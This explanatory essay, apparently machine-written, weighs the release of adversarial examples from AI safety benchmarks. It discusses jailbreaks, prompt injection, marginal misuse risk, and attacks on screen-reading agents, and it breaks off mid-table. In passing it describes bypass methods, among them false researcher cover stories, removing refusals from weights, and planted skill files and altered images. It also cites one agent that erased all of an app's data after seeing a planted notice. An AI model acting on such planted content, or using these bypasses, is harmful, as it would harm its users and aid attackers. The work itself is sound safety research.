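# Responsible publication of adversarial examples from AI safety benchmarks

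## What safety benchmarks publish, and the argument for publishing it

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare how safely different models behave. Many of the inputs are attacks, meaning prompts or doctored screenshots designed to make a model misbehave. Other researchers need those attacks to repeat the measurement, but a criminal could try them on a real system. Benchmark developers therefore have to decide how much to publish.

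*DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outsider can steer agents that shop and book on a phone by changing only the title or picture of a listing. These are computer-use agents, models that operate a device, usually by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The team worked with captured screens because the most realistic test, posting doctored listings on Amazon or Booking, would have exposed real customers to them. They captured the screen at the moment of choice in seven commercial apps, altered the image, and compared the agent's choice on the clean and altered versions. With three imitation apps that the team built, the benchmark has 1,000 clean test items and 36,672 altered ones. In the worst case among the commercial apps, the alterations steered 52.2% of choices to the attacker's item.

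Hu and colleagues chose to release the paired screenshots, with notes on where each title and image sits on the screen, instead of publishing only that percentage. In their ethics statement, they describe the release as meant for measurement and defence research, "not for one-click attack deployment".

### Attacks and how benchmarks count them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model or agent do something its developer meant to prevent. Suppose a company's image sorter is meant to classify photographs by what they show. A photograph of a teapot with the word "bicycle" taped to it is an adversarial example if the sorter files it under bicycles. The two kinds that matter most here differ in who carries out the attack.

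In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and finds a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. For example, a publisher's chatbot might be told to keep the ending of a detective novel secret, and a reader might get the culprit's name out of it by asking for a rhyme about the arrest. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in content that an agent reads while working for that user. For example, a cook might add a line to a recipe page telling AI assistants to call this the best soup in town, and an agent asked only to summarise the recipe might repeat the claim.

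The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model or agent does what the attacker wanted. If the agent praises the soup in 12 of 40 trials, the rate is 30%. Benchmarks differ in what they count as an attempt. Hu and colleagues run each item ten times by default and count a run only if the agent picks the attacker's item on the altered screen and does not pick it on the clean one. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests desktop agents on 300 tasks with harmless instructions but harmful surroundings, such as a phishing site posing as a login page. Each task is run three times, and the attack counts as successful if any run ends in harm. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, independently each time, the rate is 30% when every run counts separately and about 66% (1 − 0.7³) under the any-of-three rule. So the 73.0% that Ding and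 colleagues report for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is not comparable with the 52.2% on the shopping screens.

These two figures also don't give the probability of harm in the world. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate, mostly without regard to how bad each failure would be. It also found that 81% test only for risks that researchers had defined in advance, typically with fixed inputs. The 81% figure matters for publication because a fixed list of attacks shown to work on named models can be posted online.

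### What there is to publish

A benchmark consists of several materials, and its builders can release some and withhold others. The list below ranks these materials roughly from least to most useful to an attacker.

1. Aggregate scores. An attacker who sees only the success rate for each model learns which model gives way most often, and nothing about how to make it do so.

2. Attack categories. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-BENCH*, sort 570 test cases for tool-using agents into nine types of risk and give a safety rate for each. Averaged over 13 models, agents stayed safe in 38.58% of cases where a user attacked them directly by prompt injection or jailbreak, but in only 27.34% where the attack sat in files or other surroundings. A reader learns from this where to aim.

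3. Redacted examples. These show the shape of an attack with the payload removed, the payload being the part that produces the attack when placed where a model will read it. The public version of *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), on attacks against agents that load reusable "skills", has its sensitive payloads blanked out. The researchers distribute data under controlled access, on terms that forbid redistribution and commercial reuse.

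4. Exact prompts. Here the attacker only has to copy. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) comes with real payloads of the kind that poison a code repository, for testing the coding agents that read it. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026), a study of image generators, the researchers went the other way and withheld harmful prompts that a reader could reuse directly against commercial services.

5. Screenshots. A screenshot adds the setting: how the planted text looks on the page, where it sits and what surrounds it. The release by Hu and colleagues reaches this level.

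6. Full trajectories. A trajectory is the ordered record of inputs, actions and results by which an attack reaches its goal. Chen and colleagues release example records of this sort, made with imitation tools. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that hunt for security holes in phone apps, the researchers publish the test environments and 495 probes but withhold the agents' exploits and run logs, which would give an attacker a working exploit against the app versions they tested.

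7. The program that generates new attacks. A developer can block a published list item by item, but a generator keeps producing items that are on no list. Chen and colleagues built a pipeline in which several models draft the instructions, the imitation tools and the scoring criteria for each case before a human reviews it, and they print the prompts that drive it. They acknowledge that parts of the method could be repurposed to probe deployed agents. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), on text attacks that exploit differences between human and machine reading, the researchers exclude turnkey attack pipelines tuned to any vendor's service.

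The order can vary by case. For example, a prompt that works on every model is more useful to an attacker than a screenshot of an online shop that has since changed its layout. Authors also mix levels, and some restrict access to part of the release or delay it.

### The five claims

The basic argument for publishing a benchmark is that two models' scores are comparable only if both took the same test, and other researchers can check a score only if they can run the test themselves. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, expects every submission to offer some reasonable way to reproduce its results, but does not require code. On its checklist, authors also state what safeguards they have put in place for data or models with a high risk of misuse. Many of the arguments below come from those checklist answers or from short ethics statements, so most are only a sentence or two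 long.

This reconstruction draws on several authors' statements, and each author relies on only part of the argument.

1. The patterns are already known, or cheap to reproduce, so an attacker gains little from seeing them again.
2. A screenshot is not an attack. It does nothing until somebody puts its content in front of a working agent.
3. A single step is not a full attack. Changing an agent's next action still leaves the attacker short of the final goal.
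4. Fixes outrun exploitation. Developers and defenders will use the examples to close the hole before attackers can do much with them.
5. An institution reviewed the release, so the judgement does not rest with the authors alone.

The first four claims all concern marginal misuse risk, the extra harm to expect from a publication compared with what attackers could do without it. Very roughly, that harm is the product of four factors: how much ability the publication adds, the chance that an example works outside the benchmark, the chance that a working example leads to the attacker's goal, and the damage possible before a fix arrives. Each claim is that one of these factors is near zero, so an author who can support one claim needs only that one. If the patterns add nothing, for example, it hardly matters how slow the fixes are. An author who thinks each factor is only fairly small needs several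 of the claims. The claim about institutional review concerns only who, besides the authors, has checked the estimate.

Several authors defend publication on the ground that the attacks were already known. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, presents software that inspects an agent's actions before they run, and publishes with it seven multi-step patterns of abuse, such as stealing credentials or installing something that survives a restart. Yang concedes that the list is in a sense a short catalogue of ways to abuse an agent, but judges publication "net positive", partly because all seven patterns already appear in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and in standard manuals for security testers. *Beyond the Payload* likewise argues that earlier work had documented every injection technique in its benchmark and that its new contribution is the measurement. The further claim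 that documented attacks are easy to reproduce comes from the reconstruction of the argument, which assumes that anyone who can read the catalogue can write the example.

Two other papers also conclude that publication adds little, for different reasons. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), the browser agents resisted every hand-crafted attack, and the researchers infer that the "marginal uplift from release is small". *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) contains 864 attacks in which one agent, posing as a travel, property or insurance service, tries to talk another into giving up private data or acting against its user. The privacy attacks succeeded in up to 88% of cases, but the researchers still plan to release the data and logs. They argue that the attacks are embedded in particular conversations, which makes them "distinct from readily weaponizable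 prompt injection templates", and that to their knowledge nobody has yet deployed a system like the one they tested.

The claim that a screenshot is not an attack is blunter than anything in these papers. Hu and colleagues come closest, stressing that they altered only captured images, published nothing on the live platforms and completed no transactions. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their tools, which are sandboxed imitations with no real credentials or operational exploit payloads. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* uses planted web addresses with endings that internet standards reserve for testing. These are mainly precautions against harm from the researchers' own experiments, but the claim extends the same reassurance to what readers might do with the files. The ethics statement by Ding and colleagues shows that these are separate matters.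 It covers the isolated virtual machines, invented credentials and rebuilt phishing pages, and announces the open release, but does not discuss misuse by readers.

The claim about single steps has the least support in the papers' own text. Hu and colleagues score one choice on one frozen screen, and Yang scores each scenario separately, clearing the agent's history in between. Both benchmarks therefore consist of single-step examples, in the sense that each input gets one verdict. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Yang gives this as a reason for release, though a defender of such releases could fairly do so. The argument would not apply to Chen and colleagues' benchmark, because its cases require dozens of actions and are judged on the whole record.

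The papers mostly make weaker claims about fixes than the slogan does. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* judges that the value of disclosure to defenders outweighs the remaining risk, because nobody can build a robust countermeasure to an attack they cannot characterise, and it commits to notifying six vendors. Yang expects the public detector to help defenders who cannot afford a red team, meaning staff who attack their own employer's systems to find the holes. Yang can therefore argue that publishing helps even though the patterns are already known, because the detector is new. Only *MobileCybench* ties its release schedule to the fixes themselves. Its researchers reported 23 new vulnerabilities to the apps' maintainers, have released runnable reference versions of five that are already public, and will add the rest as fixes ship. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* describes reporting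 the problem to OpenAI and Google on August 24, 2026, and receiving no substantive reply from either by September 15.

The review body that authors mention is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves research involving human subjects. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, the board's "minimal-risk" classification concerns people who took a survey containing some harmful text, and the paper cites it to explain why they were offered no formal follow-up. The study in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* was outside the board's authority. Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both answer "not applicable" to the question about IRB approval on the NeurIPS checklist. None of these papers presents a board's decision as approval of the release. The reconstruction includes the claim because ethics sections often discuss the IRB and what to publish within a few sentences of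 each other, so a reader can easily assume that the board's decision covers publication.

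## How much a published example adds to what an attacker already has

Suppose a benchmark contains a prompt that gets a chatbot to write a convincing scam letter. A swindler who already writes such letters, or who knows another chatbot that will do it on request, gains almost nothing by copying the prompt, so publishing it carries almost no marginal misuse risk from that swindler.

### Putting numbers on it

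The idea came into AI policy through the dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Sayash Kapoor and colleagues did much to establish it there in 2024. A downloaded model may explain how to pick a lock, but so does a library book, so the explanation alone is weak evidence that releasing the model did harm. The same reasoning applies to a published attack, and it fits in a short formula:

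marginal misuse risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here N is the number of people who would try to use the example for harm, p₁ is their chance of success with it, p₀ is their chance without it, and H is the harm from one success. The formula includes every factor in the usual argument for publishing. An example that fails on real systems, or gives an attacker only part of what they need, keeps p₁ close to p₀. A quick fix keeps N small because few people can use the example before then.

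Two cases with invented numbers show how the formula behaves.

*A patched commercial model.* Researchers publish jailbreaks for a chatbot after its developer has blocked them, and 2,000 swindlers try them. Without the prompts, 20% of the swindlers would have completed a scam. With them, 20.1% do, because a few prompts still work after small changes. Each scam costs its victim $500, so the expected added harm is 2,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $1,000.

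In a hypothetical case, a published jailbreak gets an open-weight model to answer questions about weapons, and the developer cannot patch the copies people have downloaded. Over five years, 100 people try to use the jailbreak for a mass attack, 20 each year. It raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected added harm is 100 × 0.00001 × 1,000, or one death.

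The weapons jailbreak has a twentieth as many users as the scam prompts and raises their chances of success by a hundredth as much, but one expected death is far worse than $1,000 of fraud. The estimate of deaths is also much less certain. Anyone can run the scam prompts on the current chatbot and see how many still work, but no study could detect a rise in success rate from one to two in 100,000 among people planning mass murder. The expected toll would be ten deaths if the true rise were ten times larger, and zero if those people could have got the same help elsewhere.

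A claim that a release adds little is therefore mostly a claim about p₀, the attacker's chances without it. Those chances depend on every other source of help, including other models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model can look for another that will comply.

### Attackers who got by without a benchmark

In January 2025, Google reported that state-backed hackers had pasted public jailbreak prompts into its chatbot, Gemini, without success. The published prompts added roughly nothing for those hackers on that model. The November follow-up, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), describes hackers who got past a refusal with a cover story. One hacker with ties to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The hacker then claimed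 to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which security enthusiasts attack practice systems, and got useful help. Many of the hacker's later requests opened with the same story. An Iranian state-backed group tried posing as students finishing a university project.

Attackers can think of lying about who they are without a benchmark, so these cases support the view that publication adds little. But the sample is biased, because Google can report only the misuse it notices and would miss an attacker who used a published jailbreak without drawing attention. Google also says it has since strengthened the model and its filters against such requests, so it is unclear from these cases whether the same cover stories would work today.

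The largest test of what help models will give attackers came in October 2026 from Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. It sent 134 models requests that a person planning an attack might make. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* reports that there were more than 200 requests, each sent in three forms, with an open declaration of terrorist intent, as part of a covert operation, and from a self-described safety researcher. The National counts 627 prompts per model. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Eighty-one models failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and two passed provisionally.

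These counts don't show that attackers can do without jailbreaks, because a model could be among the 132 after failing on only a handful of its 627 prompts. The rates for each form of request are much lower. Askers who declared themselves terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, as The National reports. Those who claimed to be safety researchers got one in 16.9%. A false claim to be a researcher is itself a jailbreak, but anybody can invent it in a few seconds. An attacker satisfied with that success rate across many models has little use for a published collection of prompts.

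The test does not measure the quantity the formula needs. As CBS News notes, it scores whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use that material in practice. A smaller pilot in July came closer to a marginal measure because it compared answers with what a web search easily turns up. Tech Against Terrorism ran almost 2,500 prompts across 27 models and found that around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond that baseline. But web search is too low a baseline for a newly published jailbreak, because the attacker can also use every model that gave those answers, and the more such models there are, the less one more jailbreak adds.

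Prompts matter less for open-weight models because users can also edit the weights so that the model stops refusing, a process called abliteration. All 13 models stripped this way in the October test failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 before the change and about 3 after it. Stripped copies of new models took more than 24 days to appear online in 2024 and now take less than three on average, according to Enter.co. Once a stripped copy is available, a published jailbreak for the same model adds almost nothing for anyone who can run the copy.

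Not everybody can use a model stripped of its guardrails, and a small one may not have much useful knowledge. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it could help, from its guardrails, which determine how much of that help it gives. Even without guardrails, a weak model may give less help than a jailbroken strong one. The gap is shrinking, since some stripped models are only months behind the frontier, according to the report that CBS News describes.

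### Browser agents that resisted every attack

Computer-use agents provide the clearest evidence that a published attack can be harmless. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* introduces a benchmark, CUA-HandCrafted, that tests whether text planted on a web page can hijack an agent. Earlier studies had reported success rates between 42% and 98%, mostly on models that developers have since replaced. The paper's author wrote new attacks by hand, using the techniques those studies describe, and tried them on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in imitation websites for banking, email, shopping and similar services.

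None of 140 attacks worked on tasks that take between 4 and 12 actions. The author excluded a banking task whose correct answer changed partway through the experiment. With that task included, 2 of 158 attacks worked, both on the banking task. Of the full benchmark's 793 runs, 564 are shorter tests on two older models. About 6.5% of those attacks succeeded, and the successful ones made the agent stop work early.

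In 48 runs on Claude models, the author varied the standing instructions from a warning that all page content is untrusted to encouragement to follow any notice on the page. The attacks failed under every version, which suggests that the models' resistance comes from training rather than from the instructions.

Someone who copied these browser attacks today would probably waste their time. But zero successes in 140 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%, the upper end of the paper's 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an attacker whose text reached 1,000 agents would expect 26 successes, which could be enough if each attempt cost almost nothing.

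### Public attacks that kept working

The same two models were much more vulnerable as coding agents. The paper also reports on a sister benchmark in which the agent loads a "skill", which is a file of task instructions, and the attacker has written that file. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of three hand-written methods succeeded in all 40 attempts, and the other two failed in all 80 of theirs. Against GPT-5.4, the best method succeeded in 79 of 100 attempts, and the six methods averaged 66.8%.

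The author attributes the difference to developers training their models hard against browser attacks, because public tests concentrate on them, and paying less attention to skill files. Whatever the cause, the author's inference that release adds little fits the browser attacks, which failed, but the same public release includes the methods and logs for the attacks on coding agents, which succeeded up to 100% of the time on the same models.

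A public attack can also work on the successor to the model it was made for. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests model safeguards, examined the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of requests in every domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

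This is good evidence that old public prompts can retain their full effect, but weaker evidence about marginal risk. Struppek and colleagues estimated that reusing the public jailbreak took about 15 minutes. They also built their own in about 45 minutes, and it succeeded 99.6% of the time. The public prompt therefore saved someone with their skills about half an hour. It could help a person who would never have managed to write a working jailbreak much more, because for that person p₀ is close to zero. The people who gain most from a copied prompt are probably also the least able to do anything dangerous with the answer, though nobody in this literature has measured how strong that effect is.

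The team used DeepSeek's own online service, so the jailbreak gave them the full model without powerful hardware. A copy with its refusals removed would not have offered that. But DeepSeek could block a known prompt on its service. The vulnerability is permanent only in downloaded copies, and people who run those can also remove the refusals.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

A published example saves an attacker the work of finding another as good, so one way to put a ceiling on what it adds is to measure that work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that finding a universal jailbreak (one that works on most harmful requests in a domain) took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

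The FAR.AI leaderboard of July 2026 puts prices on this. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, nearly all from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. A program drew 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

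| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The counts are probably too low. When the team checked its automatic scoring against human judgement on 600 answers, the scoring had missed about 24% of the successes and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The team did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

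On these figures, a published jailbreak for Grok 4.5 replaces about $58 of searching, and one for Claude Fable 5 would replace at least $14,000, more than 200 times as much. A jailbreak for a well-defended model therefore adds most when that model can do something that less-defended models cannot. An attacker who wants information that Grok 4.5 also has will not pay for a way into Claude Fable 5.

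The prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software for combining and testing techniques, according to both the technical report and the announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This makes them harder to use in defence of publishing, because an attacker without that software must first build it or do the testing by hand. Benchmarks often ship with this kind of software because other researchers need it to repeat the measurement. The software may therefore save an attacker more than the examples do.

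### Who would use them

N in the formula is above zero. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and published the results in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the group's factions used several of the best-known chatbots for weapons support, planning attacks and reviewing them afterwards. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives came to the camps and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users worked around the refusal, asked the outside trainers for help or switched accounts.

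The interviews show that an organised group wanted jailbreaks and got them through people it trusted, but not how much the AI helped. Juelich does not measure the gain or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI, and the study did not test the methods against the newest safeguards. A group with its own trainers has a high p₀ and needs published prompts less than a group without trainers. But the trainers have to keep their material current as developers block old methods, and a tested public collection would make that easier. The published summary does not trace where the trainers' methods came from.

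Staff at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that they had also seen extremists on Telegram share prompts and links to chatbot conversations, and split the cost of subscriptions. A separate tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 real attacks or plots in which someone used an AI tool as an assistant, according to Enter.co. None of these reports identifies a case in which an attacker used an example from a safety benchmark.

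### What "already public" leaves out

When a benchmark publishes an attack, the technique is usually already public. Yang, for instance, defends publishing seven patterns of agent abuse by arguing that a standard catalogue already contains them. But an attacker using a catalogue must still find the technique among many others, turn it into working text and learn whether it succeeds against a particular current model, and a benchmark does this work for its readers.

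The leaderboard shows how much it helps to know which techniques work. Random search and the expert drew on the same 67 techniques. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46.2%. At these rates, a person picking at random would need about 16 tries to find a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a person with the expert's list would need one or two. Timm and colleagues found that the expert succeeded mostly against the same weak points as random search, so the expert's advantage was knowing which techniques to include and which to leave out. A table of success rates for each technique would give a reader much of that knowledge. The team redacted some details of the successful combinations from the public report.

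The coding-agent results show the same effect on a smaller scale. Three skill-file methods looked equally plausible from their descriptions, but against Claude Sonnet 4.6 one always worked and the other two never did. An attacker with only the descriptions would have had to test the methods to learn this, and the paper's published results make that testing unnecessary.

Public prompts also become less effective over time, which weakens the claim. Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote the techniques they collected, because they expected exact public wording to work less well after developers had blocked it. They think the underlying mechanism carries over. If so, some existing public jailbreaks no longer work as written, and a set of examples recently verified on current models is more useful than its familiar techniques would suggest. The jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an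 exception to their expectation, but an attacker can find such exceptions only by trying the prompts.

Exact wording may matter a great deal for agents too. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* suggests that its hand-written browser attacks failed because earlier studies owed their success to wording that software had optimised by trial and error. Most of those studies never released that wording, so the author could not copy it. If so, an attacker may be unable to use a thoroughly documented technique from its description alone, and publishing the optimised text would add a lot even though the technique is old.

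The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The newer models are also better defended. In Anthropic's own tests, browser attacks succeeded 49.36% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, so the original text might also fail on the newer models. The author tried a simple automated search for better wording, with five attempts for each combination of task and attack and about $10 of computing in total. It failed in all 100 runs, but the author acknowledges that this is little evidence of what an attacker with a trained system and thousands of attempts could do.

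Judging releases one at a time also understates their combined effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly before the developer has fixed it, and note that many finders publish on the social network X anyway. Each post adds to what attackers already have, so the next finder has a stronger case that such attacks are already public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 20 releases cuts the remaining work of finding a jailbreak by 10%. Each finder could fairly call their contribution small, but together the releases would remove about 88% of the work (1 − 0.9²⁰).

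Authors who instead rely on a low success rate have to consider whether that rate holds for other attacks and domains. The browser attacks failed on models that skill files could hijack every time. The expert found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on Grok 4.5, after finding ten on its predecessor, but Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations on the leaderboard, but the team had left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies because they cost too much to run at that scale. Shortly after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

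## When a screenshot records an attack and when it is one

A screenshot of an attack can become an attack if an agent sees it, and that can happen as easily as someone posting it on a page the agent will visit. The effect depends on what the picture contains and on how the agent reads its screen.

### How an agent reads the screen

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-use agent with three parts that work in a loop. A screen parser draws numbered boxes around the buttons, text and images it finds in a screenshot, and writes a list describing them. A vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, receives the marked-up screenshot, resized to fit, along with the list, the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and notes on earlier steps. The model answers in text, and software turns the parts that follow a set format into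 clicks, keystrokes or commands. The screen changes and the agent takes another screenshot. Some agents skip the parser and give the model the plain screenshot.

The user's request, a seller's product title and a stranger's photograph all reach the same model, which has to work out whose instructions to follow. The model may not be able to distinguish a picture of a warning box from a real one.

Benchmarks store screenshots partly because live pages change. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two searches for the same word on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, with one product photo in different places among different products. With a stored screen, the clean and altered versions differ only in what the researchers planted. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, built both a live phone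 test and a stored one. They note that live tests take longer and that slow hardware or networks can affect the result. They made 840 tasks and more than 2,500 attack scenarios from 210 screenshots of 14 commercial apps.

Screenshots are also evidence of what happened. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep each run's screenshots with the model's outputs, the resulting actions and a check of the machine's final state, to see at what point an attack failed.

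### A record, a lure or an altered image

Suppose an agent is buying a train ticket. One published screenshot shows the ordinary timetable page that was on screen while a dishonest user talked the agent into misusing someone else's account. This is a record of what the agent saw. A second shows the page with a banner falsely claiming that the ticket office has closed. This is a visible lure, and anyone who can read the banner can rebuild it. A third shows the page with a holiday advert whose pixels somebody has changed, too slightly for a person to notice, so that a particular model buys the wrong ticket. This is an altered image, and the file itself contains the attack.

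A screenshot kept as evidence of a successful attack may well contain the lure or the altered pixels, so the researchers' reason for saving it does not settle whether it is itself an attack. That depends on whether the picture would work if somebody reposted it, what an attacker must control to get it in front of an agent, and whether it works on models other than the one the researchers tested.

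### Pictures that only record

The screenshots in *Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) are a clear example of records. The paper tests whether users can persuade phone agents to do harmful things, such as reading out someone else's private documents. Each of the 43 harmful cases pairs a captured screen with requests in ordinary language, and the attacker controls only the words.

The team kept the screenshot the same and changed the conversation. With a one-line safety instruction in place, Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 23.8% of single requests and 44.2% of four-turn conversations that built up to the same goal. The rate rose from 14.5% to 34.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 37.2% to 58.1% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Since the screenshot didn't change, it can't explain these increases.

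Reposting one of these screenshots would do nothing, because it contains no instruction. An attacker would have to type the prompt themselves, and whether the attack carries over to other models depends on its wording. For a benchmark like this one, a screenshot is not an attack, so the decision is whether to publish the prompts.

### Lures that anyone can retype

In *Hijacking JARVIS*, the planted content is visible text in places that outsiders can normally edit, such as product descriptions and posts. In the live phone test, bare instructions misled agents 9.8% of the time on average, text that a program assembled from the unwanted action and the user's task misled them 24.8% of the time, and text written by human experts misled them 28.8% of the time. The experts' text did only about four percentage points better than the program's, which suggests that publishing such text saves an attacker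 little skilled work.

The damage can still be considerable. In one run, the user asked an agent to delete a single recipe, and the agent saw a false notice that the task was impossible. It decided that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and erased all the app's data, including every other recipe.

None of these studies tested whether a screenshot of a lure works as well as the lure itself, but this hardly matters, because an attacker needs only a seller's account to type the same words into their own listing. Placing a pop-up over someone else's phone app is harder, because Android rarely gives outsiders the necessary permissions. Lures in visible text also transfer fairly well to other models. On the stored screens, each of the five models the team compared was misled more than 20% of the time on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was misled least often and GPT-4o mini most often,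 at 50.4%.

A legible screenshot of a lure reveals about as much as the exact prompt would. The release by Hu and colleagues also includes style settings for the planted text, which let other researchers reproduce the screens closely and would help an imitator do the same.

### Altered images and where they stop working

Altered images are the clearest exception to the claim, since a person with no technical skill could upload the file. In the worst case, such an image would work against any model, wherever it appeared. The ones researchers have measured are much more limited.

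Liu, Sun and colleagues placed an altered picture on web pages that agents visited during harmless tasks. In 122 of 600 runs (20.3%), the agent carried out the attacker's command on the test machine. The rate ranged from 0% to 55.8% across five models, even though each had a picture made for it. The attack depended heavily on the picture's position. In a smaller test, the model produced the attacker's command in 11 of 12 tries with the picture at its intended spot, but in none of 96 tries across eight nearby positions.

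Reposting that picture on an ordinary page would probably not work as an attack, because the attacker has to control the page layout well enough to place the picture exactly and has to know which model the visitor's agent runs.

Other altered images keep working when the request and screen change. Aichberger and colleagues first made images for a single screen, and these failed on every other screen. They then made images to work across 12 user requests and 12 screens. On new requests and screens, these succeeded every time when the model always gave its most likely answer, and 75% to 90% of the time when it answered more randomly. The altered post always came first in the social media feed, though, so its position hardly varied.

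When Zhang and colleagues let the position vary as well, earlier methods, including that of Aichberger and colleagues, averaged success rates of only about 4% to 11%, depending on the method and model. A method designed for changing pages averaged 17% to 50%. In one demonstration on an isolated local copy of a music site, a single altered image sent a browser-controlling agent to a promotional site instead of the playlist its user had asked for.

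These attacks are weakest at transferring to other models. Aichberger and colleagues made one image for three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 that worked at least 90% of the time on each, but it failed on a fourth version they had left out. Zhang and colleagues found some transfer between two related models, 14% in one direction and 19% in the other, and none to or from a model of a different family. The researchers had the parameters of all the models they targeted, so these results are little evidence about the closed commercial agents that most people use.

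Aichberger and colleagues reply that agents may one day have hundreds of millions of users, so even a one-in-a-million success rate would compromise hundreds of machines. The argument is reasonable for an attacker who spreads a picture widely, but the success rate has to include the chance that an agent encountering the picture runs one of the targeted models.

For publication, these pictures differ from lures mainly in how much work the file saves. A reader can retype a banner in a minute, but most readers could not make one of the sturdier pictures, which took between 5,000 and 74,000 rounds of computation with access to the model. The case for treating a screenshot as a working attack is therefore strongest when the file withstands changes of position and works on a widely used open-weight model.

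### VPI-Bench and its replication

A benchmark can also publish the page behind the screenshot. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) put 306 test pages online for agents to visit, imitating Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The pages carry visible lures, which are pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news pages and chat messages or emails on the other two. The malicious tasks include uploading private files and deleting data.

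The team tested eight agents and reported how often each one attempted the attacker's task and how often it completed it. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, which matched human judgement on 98% of attempts and 95% of completions. The table gives both rates, attempted first, for three of the agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
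| Claude Sonnet 3.5, full computer control | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0.0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, full computer control | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
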